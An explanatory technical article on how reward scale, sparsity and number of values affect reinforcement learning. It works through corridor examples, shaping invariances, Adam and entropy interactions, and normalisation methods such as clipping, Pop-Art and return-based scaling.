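# Reward scale, sparsity and discreteness in reinforcement learning

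## What does a reward function fix, and what does it leave open?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent might play a video game, steer a robot arm or write answers to questions. After each action it receives a single number, the reward, but it isn't told which action was right. It adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, and a robot that sorts parts might receive 1 for each part it puts in the right bin.

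Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how large the numbers are, how often the agent gets a nonzero reward, and how many different values the reward can take. These choices affect how fast an agent learns and sometimes whether it learns at all. They may also affect how well people can understand the reward function or the agent trained on it. Many of them don't change the task itself, so it isn't obvious why they matter.

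### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Some tasks, called episodic, have terminal states, where an episode ends and the agent starts again. Tasks that go on without end are called continuing.

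The running example is an agent in a corridor, four steps from the goal. At each step it can move forward or stand still. It receives a reward of 1 on the step that reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. The discount factor is 0.9.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by increasing powers of γ: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it waits one step before setting off, the return falls to 0.9⁴, about 0.656, and if it never moves, the return is 0. Discounting alone therefore gives a higher return for reaching the goal sooner.

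A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there. For the policy "always move forward", the four cells of the corridor have the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the policy. An action's advantage is its value minus the state's value. Standing still once in the first cell and then moving forward is worth 0.656, compared with the cell's value of 0.729, so standing still has an advantage of about −0.073. An optimal policy earns the highest expected return. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, averaged over the possible starting states. J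 orders all policies from worst to best, and the reward function fixes this order.

The reward hypothesis, put forward by Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) found tasks that cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. One example is a task in which an agent must go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which its position doesn't show, so no such reward function makes the two acceptable policies, and no others, optimal. For finite environments, they also gave a procedure that decides whether a suitable reward function exists and produces one if it does.

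Agents do not know the true values in advance and have to learn from experience, which they do in two main ways. In value learning, the agent keeps an estimate V of each state's value and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, and the step size α determines how far the estimate moves towards the newly observed target. Q-learning, a common method of this type, does the same for state-action pairs and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. If all estimates in the corridor start at 0 and α is 0.5, the first walk to the goal changes only the estimate for the last cell, from 0 to 0.5. The second walk raises the estimate for the cell before it to 0.225, and the estimate for the starting cell doesn't change until the fourth walk.

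Policy-gradient learning directly adjusts the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. Each change is proportional to the return or, in some versions, to the advantage, which is the difference between an action's return and the average return the agent expected. Many algorithms combine this with value learning.

### Scale, sparsity and the number of values

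The scale of a reward is its size, which a designer changes by multiplying all rewards by one positive constant. A reward is sparse if it is zero almost everywhere, as in the corridor, and dense otherwise. It is few-valued if the reward function can return only a small number of distinct values.

Sparsity is separate from the number of values a reward can take, though the two are easy to confuse because the most familiar sparse reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, has only two values. A trading program that receives nothing all day and then its profit to the cent at closing time has a sparse reward with thousands of possible values. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) mentions the reverse case, a dense reward that takes one of two values depending on which region of the world the agent is in. Scale is independent of both properties, since multiplying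 a reward by 100 leaves the zeros where they were and doesn't change the number of distinct values.

Multiplying only some of the rewards changes their relative scale and may change the task. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used a delivery game on a grid, without discounting. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, running into a sheep gives −50, and each step on white road gives −1. A coin on a cell adds 1 and stays there after the agent passes. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best route unchanged. But if only the coin's reward is tripled, an agent can move back and forth forever between a coin on white road and the empty white cell beside it, gaining 2 on each step onto the coin and losing 1 on each step off it. The total grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds the return from any delivery.

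### Which changes leave the ranking of policies alone

In the corridor, multiplying all rewards by 100 raises the return for walking to 72.9 and leaves the return for standing still at 0. Every policy's return is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding a constant looks just as innocent. Add 1 to every step, and walking to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.729, about 4.17. Standing still for ever now earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best policy is to stay away from the goal, even though reaching it still pays more than any other single step. One can work out where the switch occurs. If the agent arrives on step n, its original return is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, and adding c to every step turns this into

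10c + (1 − 9c) × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

When c is below 1/9, the factor in brackets is positive, so arriving early is still best. When c is above 1/9, the factor is negative and the ranking reverses.

The trouble arises here because the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. According to Knox and colleagues, a constant offset preserves the optimal policies if all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Continuing tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks that stop on success or failure usually do not. In Knox and colleagues' example, a grid world gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, and changing the −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that a large enough negative offset makes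 it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible. That would be true even if the fastest way to end it were to drive off a cliff.

This problem arises in practice when a program infers rewards from people's comparisons between equally long clips of behaviour. The method commonly assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes both sums by the same amount, so the comparisons carry no information about the constant. Knox and colleagues found that the method failed catastrophically in their episodic grid worlds until they added a stopgap.

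Rewards in an episodic task can be shifted safely by adding c/(1 − γ) to the last step and c to every other step. De Asis and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever, and they add the discounted offsets it would have received there to the last step. In the corridor with c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the last step receives an extra 10 and the others an extra 1. Walking then has a return of 10.729 and standing still has a return of 10, which restores the original gap of 0.729.

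This correction is a special case of potential shaping. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ(s), with 0 for terminal states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such additions never change which policies are optimal. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the corridor agent gets a reward on every step, but both returns rise by the same amount, 4.

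| Change to the corridor's reward | Rewards on the walk | Return for walking | Return for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.729 | 0 |
| All rewards times 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Plus 1 on every step | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 4.17 | 10 |
| Plus 1, but plus 10 on the last step | 1, 1, 1, 11 | 10.729 | 10 |
| Potential: minus the distance to the goal | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 2 | 4.729 | 4 |

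Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition will produce a worse policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know something about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that an addition is safe for every original reward exactly when all policies would be equally good under the added reward alone. A bare +1 per step fails this test because it totals 10 for standing still and about 3.44 for walking. With the larger last reward, the total is 10 either way, so the addition passes.

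If the transition probabilities are known and fixed, the designer can also move reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing how policies are ranked, as long as the average reward for that action stays the same. For example, if a step lands in one of two cells with equal chance, a reward of 1 in both cells gives the same ranking as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of a positive multiplier, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution.

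Many more changes to the reward are permissible if only the optimal policy must stay the same. For example, a penalty of 5 each time the corridor agent stands still in the first cell leaves walking straight to the goal optimal, but it changes the order of the policies below. A policy that stands still in the first cell half the time but always reaches the goal now ranks below one that walks a single step and then stops for good. Skalse and colleagues think it prudent to preserve the whole order because practical algorithms often do not reach the optimum.

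### What is optimal and what an agent learns

All these results concern the policies that a reward function ranks highest, not how an agent learns them. Devidze (2024) observes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that countless reward functions yield the same optimal behaviour, but that the choice among them strongly affects the speed of learning. Devidze separates a reward's invariance (whether it keeps the original optimum) from its informativeness (how much it helps the agent learn) and its interpretability (how easily people can understand it). The plain success-or-nothing reward is invariant and interpretable but not informative. Jenner and Gleave use potential shaping to turn reward functions into simpler equivalents that people can read, and they similarly warn that an algorithm may well end up with a different policy when trained on the simplified reward.

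Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is sure to leave behaviour unchanged only if the agent always takes the best action. Many algorithms deliberately keep some randomness in the policy. A standard model of such behaviour, the Boltzmann-rational policy, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β is a fixed number and the advantages are those under optimal play. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that potential shaping and redistribution leave this policy unchanged, but they do not list scaling among such transformations. In the first cell of the corridor, with β = 1, the agent moves forward about 52 per cent of the time. Multiplying the reward by 100 raises this to more than 99.9 per cent.

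Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy in a continuing task, but it can still make learning harder. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two steps give 0. With γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. These values share an offset of 100, which is the average reward of 1 per step divided by 1 − γ, and an estimation error of 2% is enough to hide the differences between states. Subtracting the average reward first leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. In the paper's experiments, standard methods performed much worse when the rewards were shifted by a constant, while methods that subtracted a running average were unaffected.

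De Asis and colleagues trained Q-learning agents to cross a 10 × 10 grid between opposite corners, with γ = 0.9. One version gave a reward of −1 on every step, and the other, sparse version gave a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before. The return under the first is always nine times the return under the second, minus ten, so policies rank in the same order under both. Yet the agents did worse with the sparse reward, on average over 100 runs and with the step size tuned separately for each reward. De Asis and colleagues suggest exploration as a possible cause. If estimates start at zero, a reward of −1 on every step lowers the estimates for moves the agent has tried and steers it towards moves it has not. With the sparse reward, all estimates stay at zero until the agent first reaches the far corner, so until then it has no reason to prefer one move to another.

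## What goes wrong when rewards are too large or too small?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the simplest learners, it makes no difference to learning either. A Q-learning agent that keeps a table of estimates, all starting at 0, behaves the same way in the corridor whether the reward at the goal is 1 or 100. With a reward of 100, every estimate is 100 times larger, so the same action still has the highest estimate.

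Most problems with reward scale come from a mismatch between the rewards and some quantity in the learner that doesn't scale with them. Such quantities include a neural network's initial outputs, a limit on the size of each update, and a bonus for random behaviour.

### From the reward to the update

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, which give rewards of 1 and 2. Its policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, so the agent initially picks each action half the time. The basic policy-gradient rule changes θ by the product of the learning rate, the return and the slope of the chosen action's log-probability, which is initially 0.5 for A. With a learning rate of 0.1, trying A once moves θ to 0.05 and raises the probability of A to 51.2 per cent.

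If all rewards are 100 times larger, the same try moves θ to 5 and the probability of A to 99.3 per cent. The agent now tries B about once in 150 choices, although B's reward is twice as large. If the rewards are 100 times smaller, θ moves by only 0.0005, and the agent needs thousands of tries to form a clear preference.

In this example, dividing the learning rate by c would exactly undo the multiplier, but nobody knows the right learning rate for a new task in advance. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that updates in many algorithms grow in proportion to the returns, so settings that work on one task fail on another. They demonstrated this with an agent that had no neural network and learned by advantage actor-critic (A2C), a method that trains a policy together with a value estimate called the critic. The agent moved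 along a chain of nine states, starting in the middle. Each step to the left gave a reward of −1, each step to the right gave a larger reward the further along it was, and reaching the right-hand end added 9. Hessel and colleagues trained 20 copies for 5,000 steps at each reward scale, and performance fell quickly when the scale was much smaller or much larger than 1.

A neural network critic adds another problem because its initial outputs come from random weights and are unrelated to the reward. Suppose it initially estimates 0.5 for two states whose true values are 1 and 0.2. The first estimate has to rise and the second has to fall. If c is 10, the true values are 10 and 2, so both estimates have to rise. If c is 0.1, the true values are 0.1 and 0.02, so both have to fall. Changing the learning rate would change the size of these corrections but not their direction. Wu, Sun and colleagues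 (2019) use this point in *ANS* to explain why scaling the reward is not the same as scaling the learning rate. They argue that when most corrections point the same way, the weights can overshoot and have to come back.

Extreme targets can also disable parts of the network. Large targets push units with bounded outputs, such as sigmoid and tanh units, towards their bounds, where the slope is almost zero and very little of the error signal reaches earlier layers. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has no upper bound, and outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is negative for every state the agent meets, the slope is 0 and the unit is "dead", meaning it stops learning, at least until changes in earlier layers revive it.

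Wu and colleagues found that a reward multiplier of 0.5 produced more dead units, which stay at zero for a whole batch of data, than larger multipliers did. Learning rate had the opposite effect, with high rates producing more dead units. They attribute the reward-scale result to smaller targets pulling down the units with positive outputs, while nothing pulls up the units already at zero.

### Why the Adam optimiser cancels only part of this

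Adam, a common method for updating network weights, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient becomes 100 times larger, the numerator and denominator both become 100 times larger, so the step stays the same. For a gradient g, the first step is the learning rate times g/(|g| + 10⁻⁸), which is almost exactly the learning rate in size unless g is tiny.

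This works for a policy network trained alone but, as Wu and colleagues point out, not for the critic, because its targets are still c times as far from zero. Fixed steps make that distance more of a problem. With a learning rate of 0.001, an output bias moves by about 0.001 per update, so it needs about 1,000 updates to raise the estimate by 1 and a million to raise it by 1,000. A whole network's estimate moves faster because many weights change together, but it still has further to go.

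Adam also can't separate the parts of a combined gradient. Many training programs add together a policy term, a value term and regularisation such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The reward scale c changes the size of the policy and value terms relative to the weight decay. A robotics paper, *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), reports that multiplying the policy-gradient loss by 0.05 played a significant role in keeping training stable, and that a smaller learning rate would not have had the same effect because of weight decay. The multiplier came from a rough calculation meant to keep the scaled returns between −1 and 1.

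Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update whose total length exceeds a limit, is another way the critic can affect the policy. In *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), agents that defended a computer network learned poorly after the experimenters added a constant to every reward. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 0.5 per step moves the values by 50. The value errors became so large that clipping shrank the policy updates along with the value updates.

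A multiplier can have the same effect. According to Wu and colleagues, if an n-layer critic's outputs become c times as large, with the increase spread evenly over its layers, the value gradient on each weight grows by a factor of c^(2 − 1/n). With three layers and c = 1,000, the value gradient grows by a factor of 100,000, while the policy gradient grows by a factor of only 1,000. If one limit applies to both gradients together, the policy's share of the update can fall a hundredfold relative to the critic's.

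Hessel and colleagues tested such safeguards on 57 Atari games, combining gradient clipping with RMSProp, an optimiser that also divides the gradient by its recent size. An agent that learned from raw scores still did very poorly compared with agents whose rewards or value targets were brought into a standard range.

### Reward scale as an inverse temperature

The effects so far concern how well an agent learns. In some methods, the scale also changes the policy that a perfect learner would end up with. These methods pay the agent for acting randomly, so that it keeps exploring. At each step it receives r + αH, where H is the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and α is a weight called the temperature. If all rewards grow by a factor of c, this becomes

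cr + αH = c × (r + (α/c)H)

The c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by c is the same as dividing the entropy weight by c.

For a single choice, the best policy under this objective is the Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1/α. If α is 1 and one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. When the rewards are ten times larger, the gap is 10, and the agent picks the worse action only about once in 22,000 choices. When they are ten times smaller, the gap is 0.1, and the agent picks the better action 52.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

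*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced a widely used method of this kind and describes it as particularly sensitive to reward scale. On a simulated four-legged robot, small rewards gave a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit the reward. Reward scale was the only setting that the researchers found they had to tune, and its best value differed between tasks. Very large rewards bring the objective close to the ordinary one, which the follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), describes as the limit as α approaches 0. This removes the incentive to explore before the agent knows which actions are good.

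Since only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, a designer can adjust the temperature α instead of the reward. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) mentions the option of changing α during training to hold the policy's entropy at a chosen level. If rewards are c times larger, the α that gives this entropy is also c times larger, so the adjustment cancels the change in scale, though the designer still has to choose the entropy level.

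The same arithmetic applies to tree search, where a program simulates possible futures and must decide which branch to examine next. A standard rule, UCT, adds an exploration term with weight C to each branch's average return. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (2025) points out that multiplying the rewards by a constant is equivalent to dividing C by that constant. With a fixed C, UCT therefore explores too little in a game with scores in the thousands and too much in one with scores below 1.

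### Changing one part of the reward changes the goal

Multiplying only one part of the reward can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 60 for driving a route, whether or not it crashes, and has a 10 per cent risk of crashing on the way. Standing still earns 0. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000, driving earns 60 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −40 on average, so standing still is best. If the penalty is 100, driving earns 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 50 on average, so driving is best. The best choice changes when the penalty passes 600.

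Whether the larger penalty is a mistake depends on how bad a crash is. If the figure of 1,000 is accurate, not driving is the right choice for the robot. But the penalty can also stop the robot from becoming a better driver. At a crash risk of 5 per cent, driving would be worth 10 even with the penalty of 1,000. A robot that starts with a risk of 10 per cent may learn to stand still before it gets the practice needed to reach 5 per cent. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't fix this, because the problem lies in the ratio of the penalty to the reward for driving.

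A language model faces the same choice when wrong answers are penalised. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model that gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −9 for an error should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change that threshold.

### What experimenters found between 2017 and 2019

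Researchers often rescaled rewards by hand before anyone studied the practice closely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) noted that several papers had multiplied rewards by 0.1 to get better results from DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as motor torques. They tried a range of multipliers on two simulated robots, with five runs per setting. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well.

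Beyond that, the results were inconsistent across robots and multipliers. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, changed the effect of the reward scale. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the problem comes from deep networks and gradient-based training. The tabular chain of Hessel and colleagues shows that the problem can occur without a deep network, although a network adds more ways for it to occur.

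No reward multiplier can be right for every environment, because "scale 1" only means the units the environment's designer happened to choose. Henderson and colleagues mention a standard task, HumanoidStandup, in which rewards can reach the millions. They advised tuning the reward scale whenever DDPG serves as a baseline, and looking for a more principled method.

Wu and colleagues proposed Adaptive Network Scaling, which searches for a good reward scale during training. It first multiplies the rewards by 8 and trains until the average return stops improving. If the result is better than at the previous scale, it multiplies by 8 again. Once an increase no longer helps, it shrinks the scale in steps of 10 per cent for as long as that improves the result. At each change it also rescales the weights so that the critic's outputs grow or shrink with the rewards and the agent doesn't have to start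 learning again.

With A2C, the gains were sometimes very large. The average return rose from −16 to 1,001 on a four-legged robot and from 45 to 1,760 on a two-legged walker, but only from 1,342 to 1,533 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. These are averages of five runs, which can be unreliable. Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm on HalfCheetah in two groups of five runs that differed only in their random seeds, and got significantly different learning curves. The gain on Hopper could therefore be luck, but the other two are probably too large for that. The search also assumes that performance rises to a single peak as the reward scale grows, which is hard to reconcile with the inconsistent effects that Henderson and colleagues found.

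Wu and colleagues concluded that making rewards 5 or 10 times larger usually does no harm to ReLU networks and may help. In most of their runs, the search reversed direction when the multiplier reached 64. In the experiments on reward scale, they multiplied the critic's rewards by c and divided the estimates passed to the policy by c, so the benefit of larger rewards can't have come from larger policy updates.

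### The 2026 tests on Catch and MinAtar

More recent tests cover a much wider range. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, used Catch, a small game in which the agent catches a falling ball with a paddle. Luo compared a plain A2C agent with one that added Pop-Art, which continually rescales the critic's targets to a standard range. Luo divided the multiplier out of the returns, then rescaled them so that random play, which averages −0.75, scores 0 and perfect play, which returns 1, scores 1. Each score summarises 12 runs.

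| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Plain A2C almost masters the game at scale 1 but learns nothing useful when the scale is very large or very small. Pop-Art fully fixes the failure at the large scale but doesn't help at the small one. Luo doesn't explain why, but the agent's settings suggest that the two failures have different causes.

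At a scale of 1,000, random play has an average return of −750, while the critic starts near 0. The agent also limits the length of each gradient to 0.5, so the critic approaches its targets slowly. Until then, the estimated advantages are very inaccurate, and large value errors may leave the policy with only a small share of each update. The entropy bonus is negligible next to rewards of this size, so nothing keeps the policy from settling on poor behavior early. Pop-Art gives the critic targets of ordinary size, so the critic doesn't start so far from them.

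Training at the small scale probably goes wrong because the entropy bonus is too large relative to the rewards. Luo's A2C has an entropy weight of 0.01. At scale 1, a catch is worth 2 more than a miss, or 200 times the entropy weight. At a scale of 0.001, the difference is 0.002, only a fifth of the entropy weight. If one action catches the ball and another misses it, the policy that maximises reward and entropy together would then choose the catch only about 55 per cent of the time. Rescaling the critic's targets doesn't help if the policy update still uses advantages in the original units. Dividing the entropy weight by 1,000 along with the rewards would directly test this explanation.

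Luo ruled out the alternative explanation that very small rewards pushed the standard deviation of the targets below Pop-Art's fixed minimum. Pop-Art divides by this standard deviation, but never by less than the minimum. In 12 runs at the small scale, the standard deviation stayed above the minimum at every update.

An entropy bonus can't explain every failure with small rewards. Luo also tested Disco103, an update rule discovered by computer search, without an entropy bonus. The rule carries a memory from one update to the next. When Luo reset this memory to zero after every update, Disco103 scored above 0.8 on Catch only at reward scales from 1 to 1,000, and it scored 0.18 at a scale of 0.1. With the memory intact, it scored above 0.8 at every scale from 0.001 to 1,000, although the result at 0.001 is uncertain because the score was 0.83 in one set of 12 runs and 0.68 in another.

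How much scale matters also depends on the task. Luo ran A2C on two games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, at five reward scales from 0.01 to 100. A scale counted as usable if the agent kept at least 80 per cent of the reward rate it had reached at scale 1. In Breakout, scales from 0.1 to 100 were usable, and the agent kept 77 per cent at 0.01. In Freeway, only scales from 1 to 10 were usable. The agent kept 70 per cent at 100, but less than 1 per cent at 0.1. At scale 1, the agent collects about a ninth as much reward per step in Freeway as in Breakout, so as the scale shrinks, a fixed entropy bonus would outweigh the reward sooner in Freeway. That fits the temperature explanation, although the two games differ in many other ways.

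## How do clipping and normalisation correct the scale, and what do they change?

Tuning a reward multiplier by hand takes many training runs for each new task and doesn't help if rewards grow as the agent improves. Automatic methods avoid this tuning. Some alter the rewards before the agent learns from them, which can change the task. Others keep the rewards and rescale the targets or errors that the critic learns from.

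### Clipping rewards to a fixed range

The deep Q-network (DQN) combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned in 2015 to play many Atari games with a single set of settings. Scores differ enormously between these games, so DQN replaces every reward r with

max(−1, min(1, r))

and limits the errors in its value estimates to the same range. Atari scores are whole numbers, so every gain becomes 1 and every loss becomes −1. This lets one step size work across the games, but it removes the difference between large and small gains. Suppose an agent has time to collect either ten 1-point rewards or one 100-point reward. The second choice is worth ten times as much in the game, but after clipping the first is worth 10 and the second is worth 1.

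In Pong, clipping changes nothing because every point is already worth 1 or −1. In Bowling, it gives a strike the same reward as knocking down a single pin. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains how clipping affects Ms. Pac-Man. Eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet only 25, but both count as 1 after clipping. The agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, while an agent trained on the real scores hunted them and scored higher.

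The distortion from clipping sometimes helps. In Time Pilot, van Hasselt and colleagues' unclipped agent learned to earn many points at once by quickly shooting a mothership and moving on to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored higher overall. Both agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gives little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, so the unclipped agent couldn't account for the later consequences of its risky strategy.

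Clipping also leaves much of the scale problem unsolved, because the size of a return depends on how often rewards come. With γ = 0.99, values are about 10 when a reward of 1 comes every ten steps, and about 0.1 when it comes every thousand steps.

### Pop-Art: normalising the critic's targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. It keeps the game's own rewards and normalises the targets that the value network learns from. For each new target Y, it updates a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ:

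μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here β determines how fast the statistics adapt to new data. The network learns to predict the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ, and the agent converts the network's output n back to the original units by computing σn + μ.

On its own, this would cause a new problem. Every time μ or σ changed, the same output n would stand for a different value, so even correct predictions would become wrong. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

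w ← (σ_old/σ_new) × w

b ← (σ_old × b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose the last layer has one input, 3, with w = 2 and b = 1, and that μ = 0 and σ = 1. The prediction is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Large targets then move μ to 10 and σ to 5. The new weight is 0.4 and the new bias is −1.8, so the network outputs 0.4 × 3 − 1.8 = −0.6, and the prediction is still 5 × (−0.6) + 10 = 7. The network learns only after this adjustment. A target of 20 is normalised to 2, so the error is 2.6 instead of 13.

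Pop-Art updates its statistics before it updates the network, so a sudden large target can't cause an unlimited update. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, which is about 100 when β is 0.0001. They also trained a small network to learn the numbers from 0 to 1,023 from their binary form, with 65,535 as every thousandth example. Normalisation without the last-layer correction that preserves predictions learned faster than no normalisation, but its errors on the ordinary numbers jumped after each large one. Pop-Art, which includes the correction, did much better than either.

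Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the length of the gradient throughout training on 57 Atari games and took the median for each game. With neither clipping nor Pop-Art, the medians for the middle 95 per cent of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so any single step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Clipping reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two, with medians from about 1 to 20.

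The effect on scores was more mixed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 100, the mean improvement was 34 points but the median was 0.4. Scores were much higher in some games and much lower in others, as one would expect when removing clipping changes the goal as well as the scale.

Pop-Art helps more clearly when one network learns many games at once, because games with large returns would otherwise dominate the shared gradient. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) gave each of the 57 games its own μ and σ. They built this into IMPALA, which trains a policy and a critic on experience from many simulators running in parallel.

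| Training on 57 games with one network | Median score without Pop-Art | Median score with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 59.7% of human | 110.7% of human |
| Original rewards | 0.3% of human | 107.0% of human |

In the first row, Pop-Art nearly doubled the score even with clipped rewards, which shows that clipping had left large differences in scale between games. The second row shows how badly a shared network can fail without any correction. The paper's text gives the last figure as 101 per cent instead of 107, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

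Hessel, Soyer and colleagues also divided the advantages in the policy update by σ. This keeps an entropy bonus in proportion to the advantages. If the bonus caused the small-scale failure on Catch in Luo's tests, this version of Pop-Art should prevent it.

### Return-based scaling: dividing the errors

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, looked for a method without settings to tune. They leave the rewards and targets alone and divide the value error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), by a number σ:

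σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) × mean(G²)

G is the return from each step onwards. The discount factor has a variance because it counts as 0 on the last step of an episode. The formula approximates the variance of the errors early in training. Its first term covers variation in the reward. Its second term covers the end of an episode, where no next value offsets the current estimate, so the error includes all of V(s).

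For an agent that walks straight to the goal in the corridor, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.19. The discount factor is 0.9 for the first three steps and 0 for the last, with a variance of 0.15, and the mean squared return is 0.75. So σ² is about 0.19 + 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 0.30, and σ is about 0.55. If all rewards are 100 times larger, σ is about 55, and the scaled errors stay the same.

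Simpler divisors don't fully correct the scale. Adding a constant to every reward may make the values much larger, but it doesn't change the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation of the errors works at first, but as the estimates improve, the divisor shrinks and magnifies the remaining noise.

Schaul and colleagues tested return-based scaling on the 57 Atari games, with one run per game. It made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single value estimate, which they attribute mainly to the Adam optimiser. Clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than return-based scaling, Pop-Art or squashing in this setting, probably because scoring often is a good strategy in many Atari games.

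The next experiment used a network with ten value estimates, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. The estimates shared most of the network, and their errors typically differed about a hundredfold between discount factors. Here return-based scaling greatly improved performance. Pop-Art did nearly as well on some measures but had a much lower median score. As in the multi-game experiment, the large gain came from balancing several learning signals within one network.

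### Dividing rewards by a running deviation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each round of updates moves the policy. Its standard implementation also keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, S ← γS + r, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of the values of S so far. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists this scaling among several details that the original description of PPO barely mentions, and concludes that many of them are necessary for PPO's claimed performance.

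The implementation doesn't subtract the mean, which avoids changing the goal in episodic tasks, but its divisor varies during training. If the standard deviation rises from 5 to 50 as the agent improves, a reward of 10 is scaled to 0.2 instead of 2, and the critic has to relearn values that were already correct. Pop-Art avoids this by adjusting the last layer.

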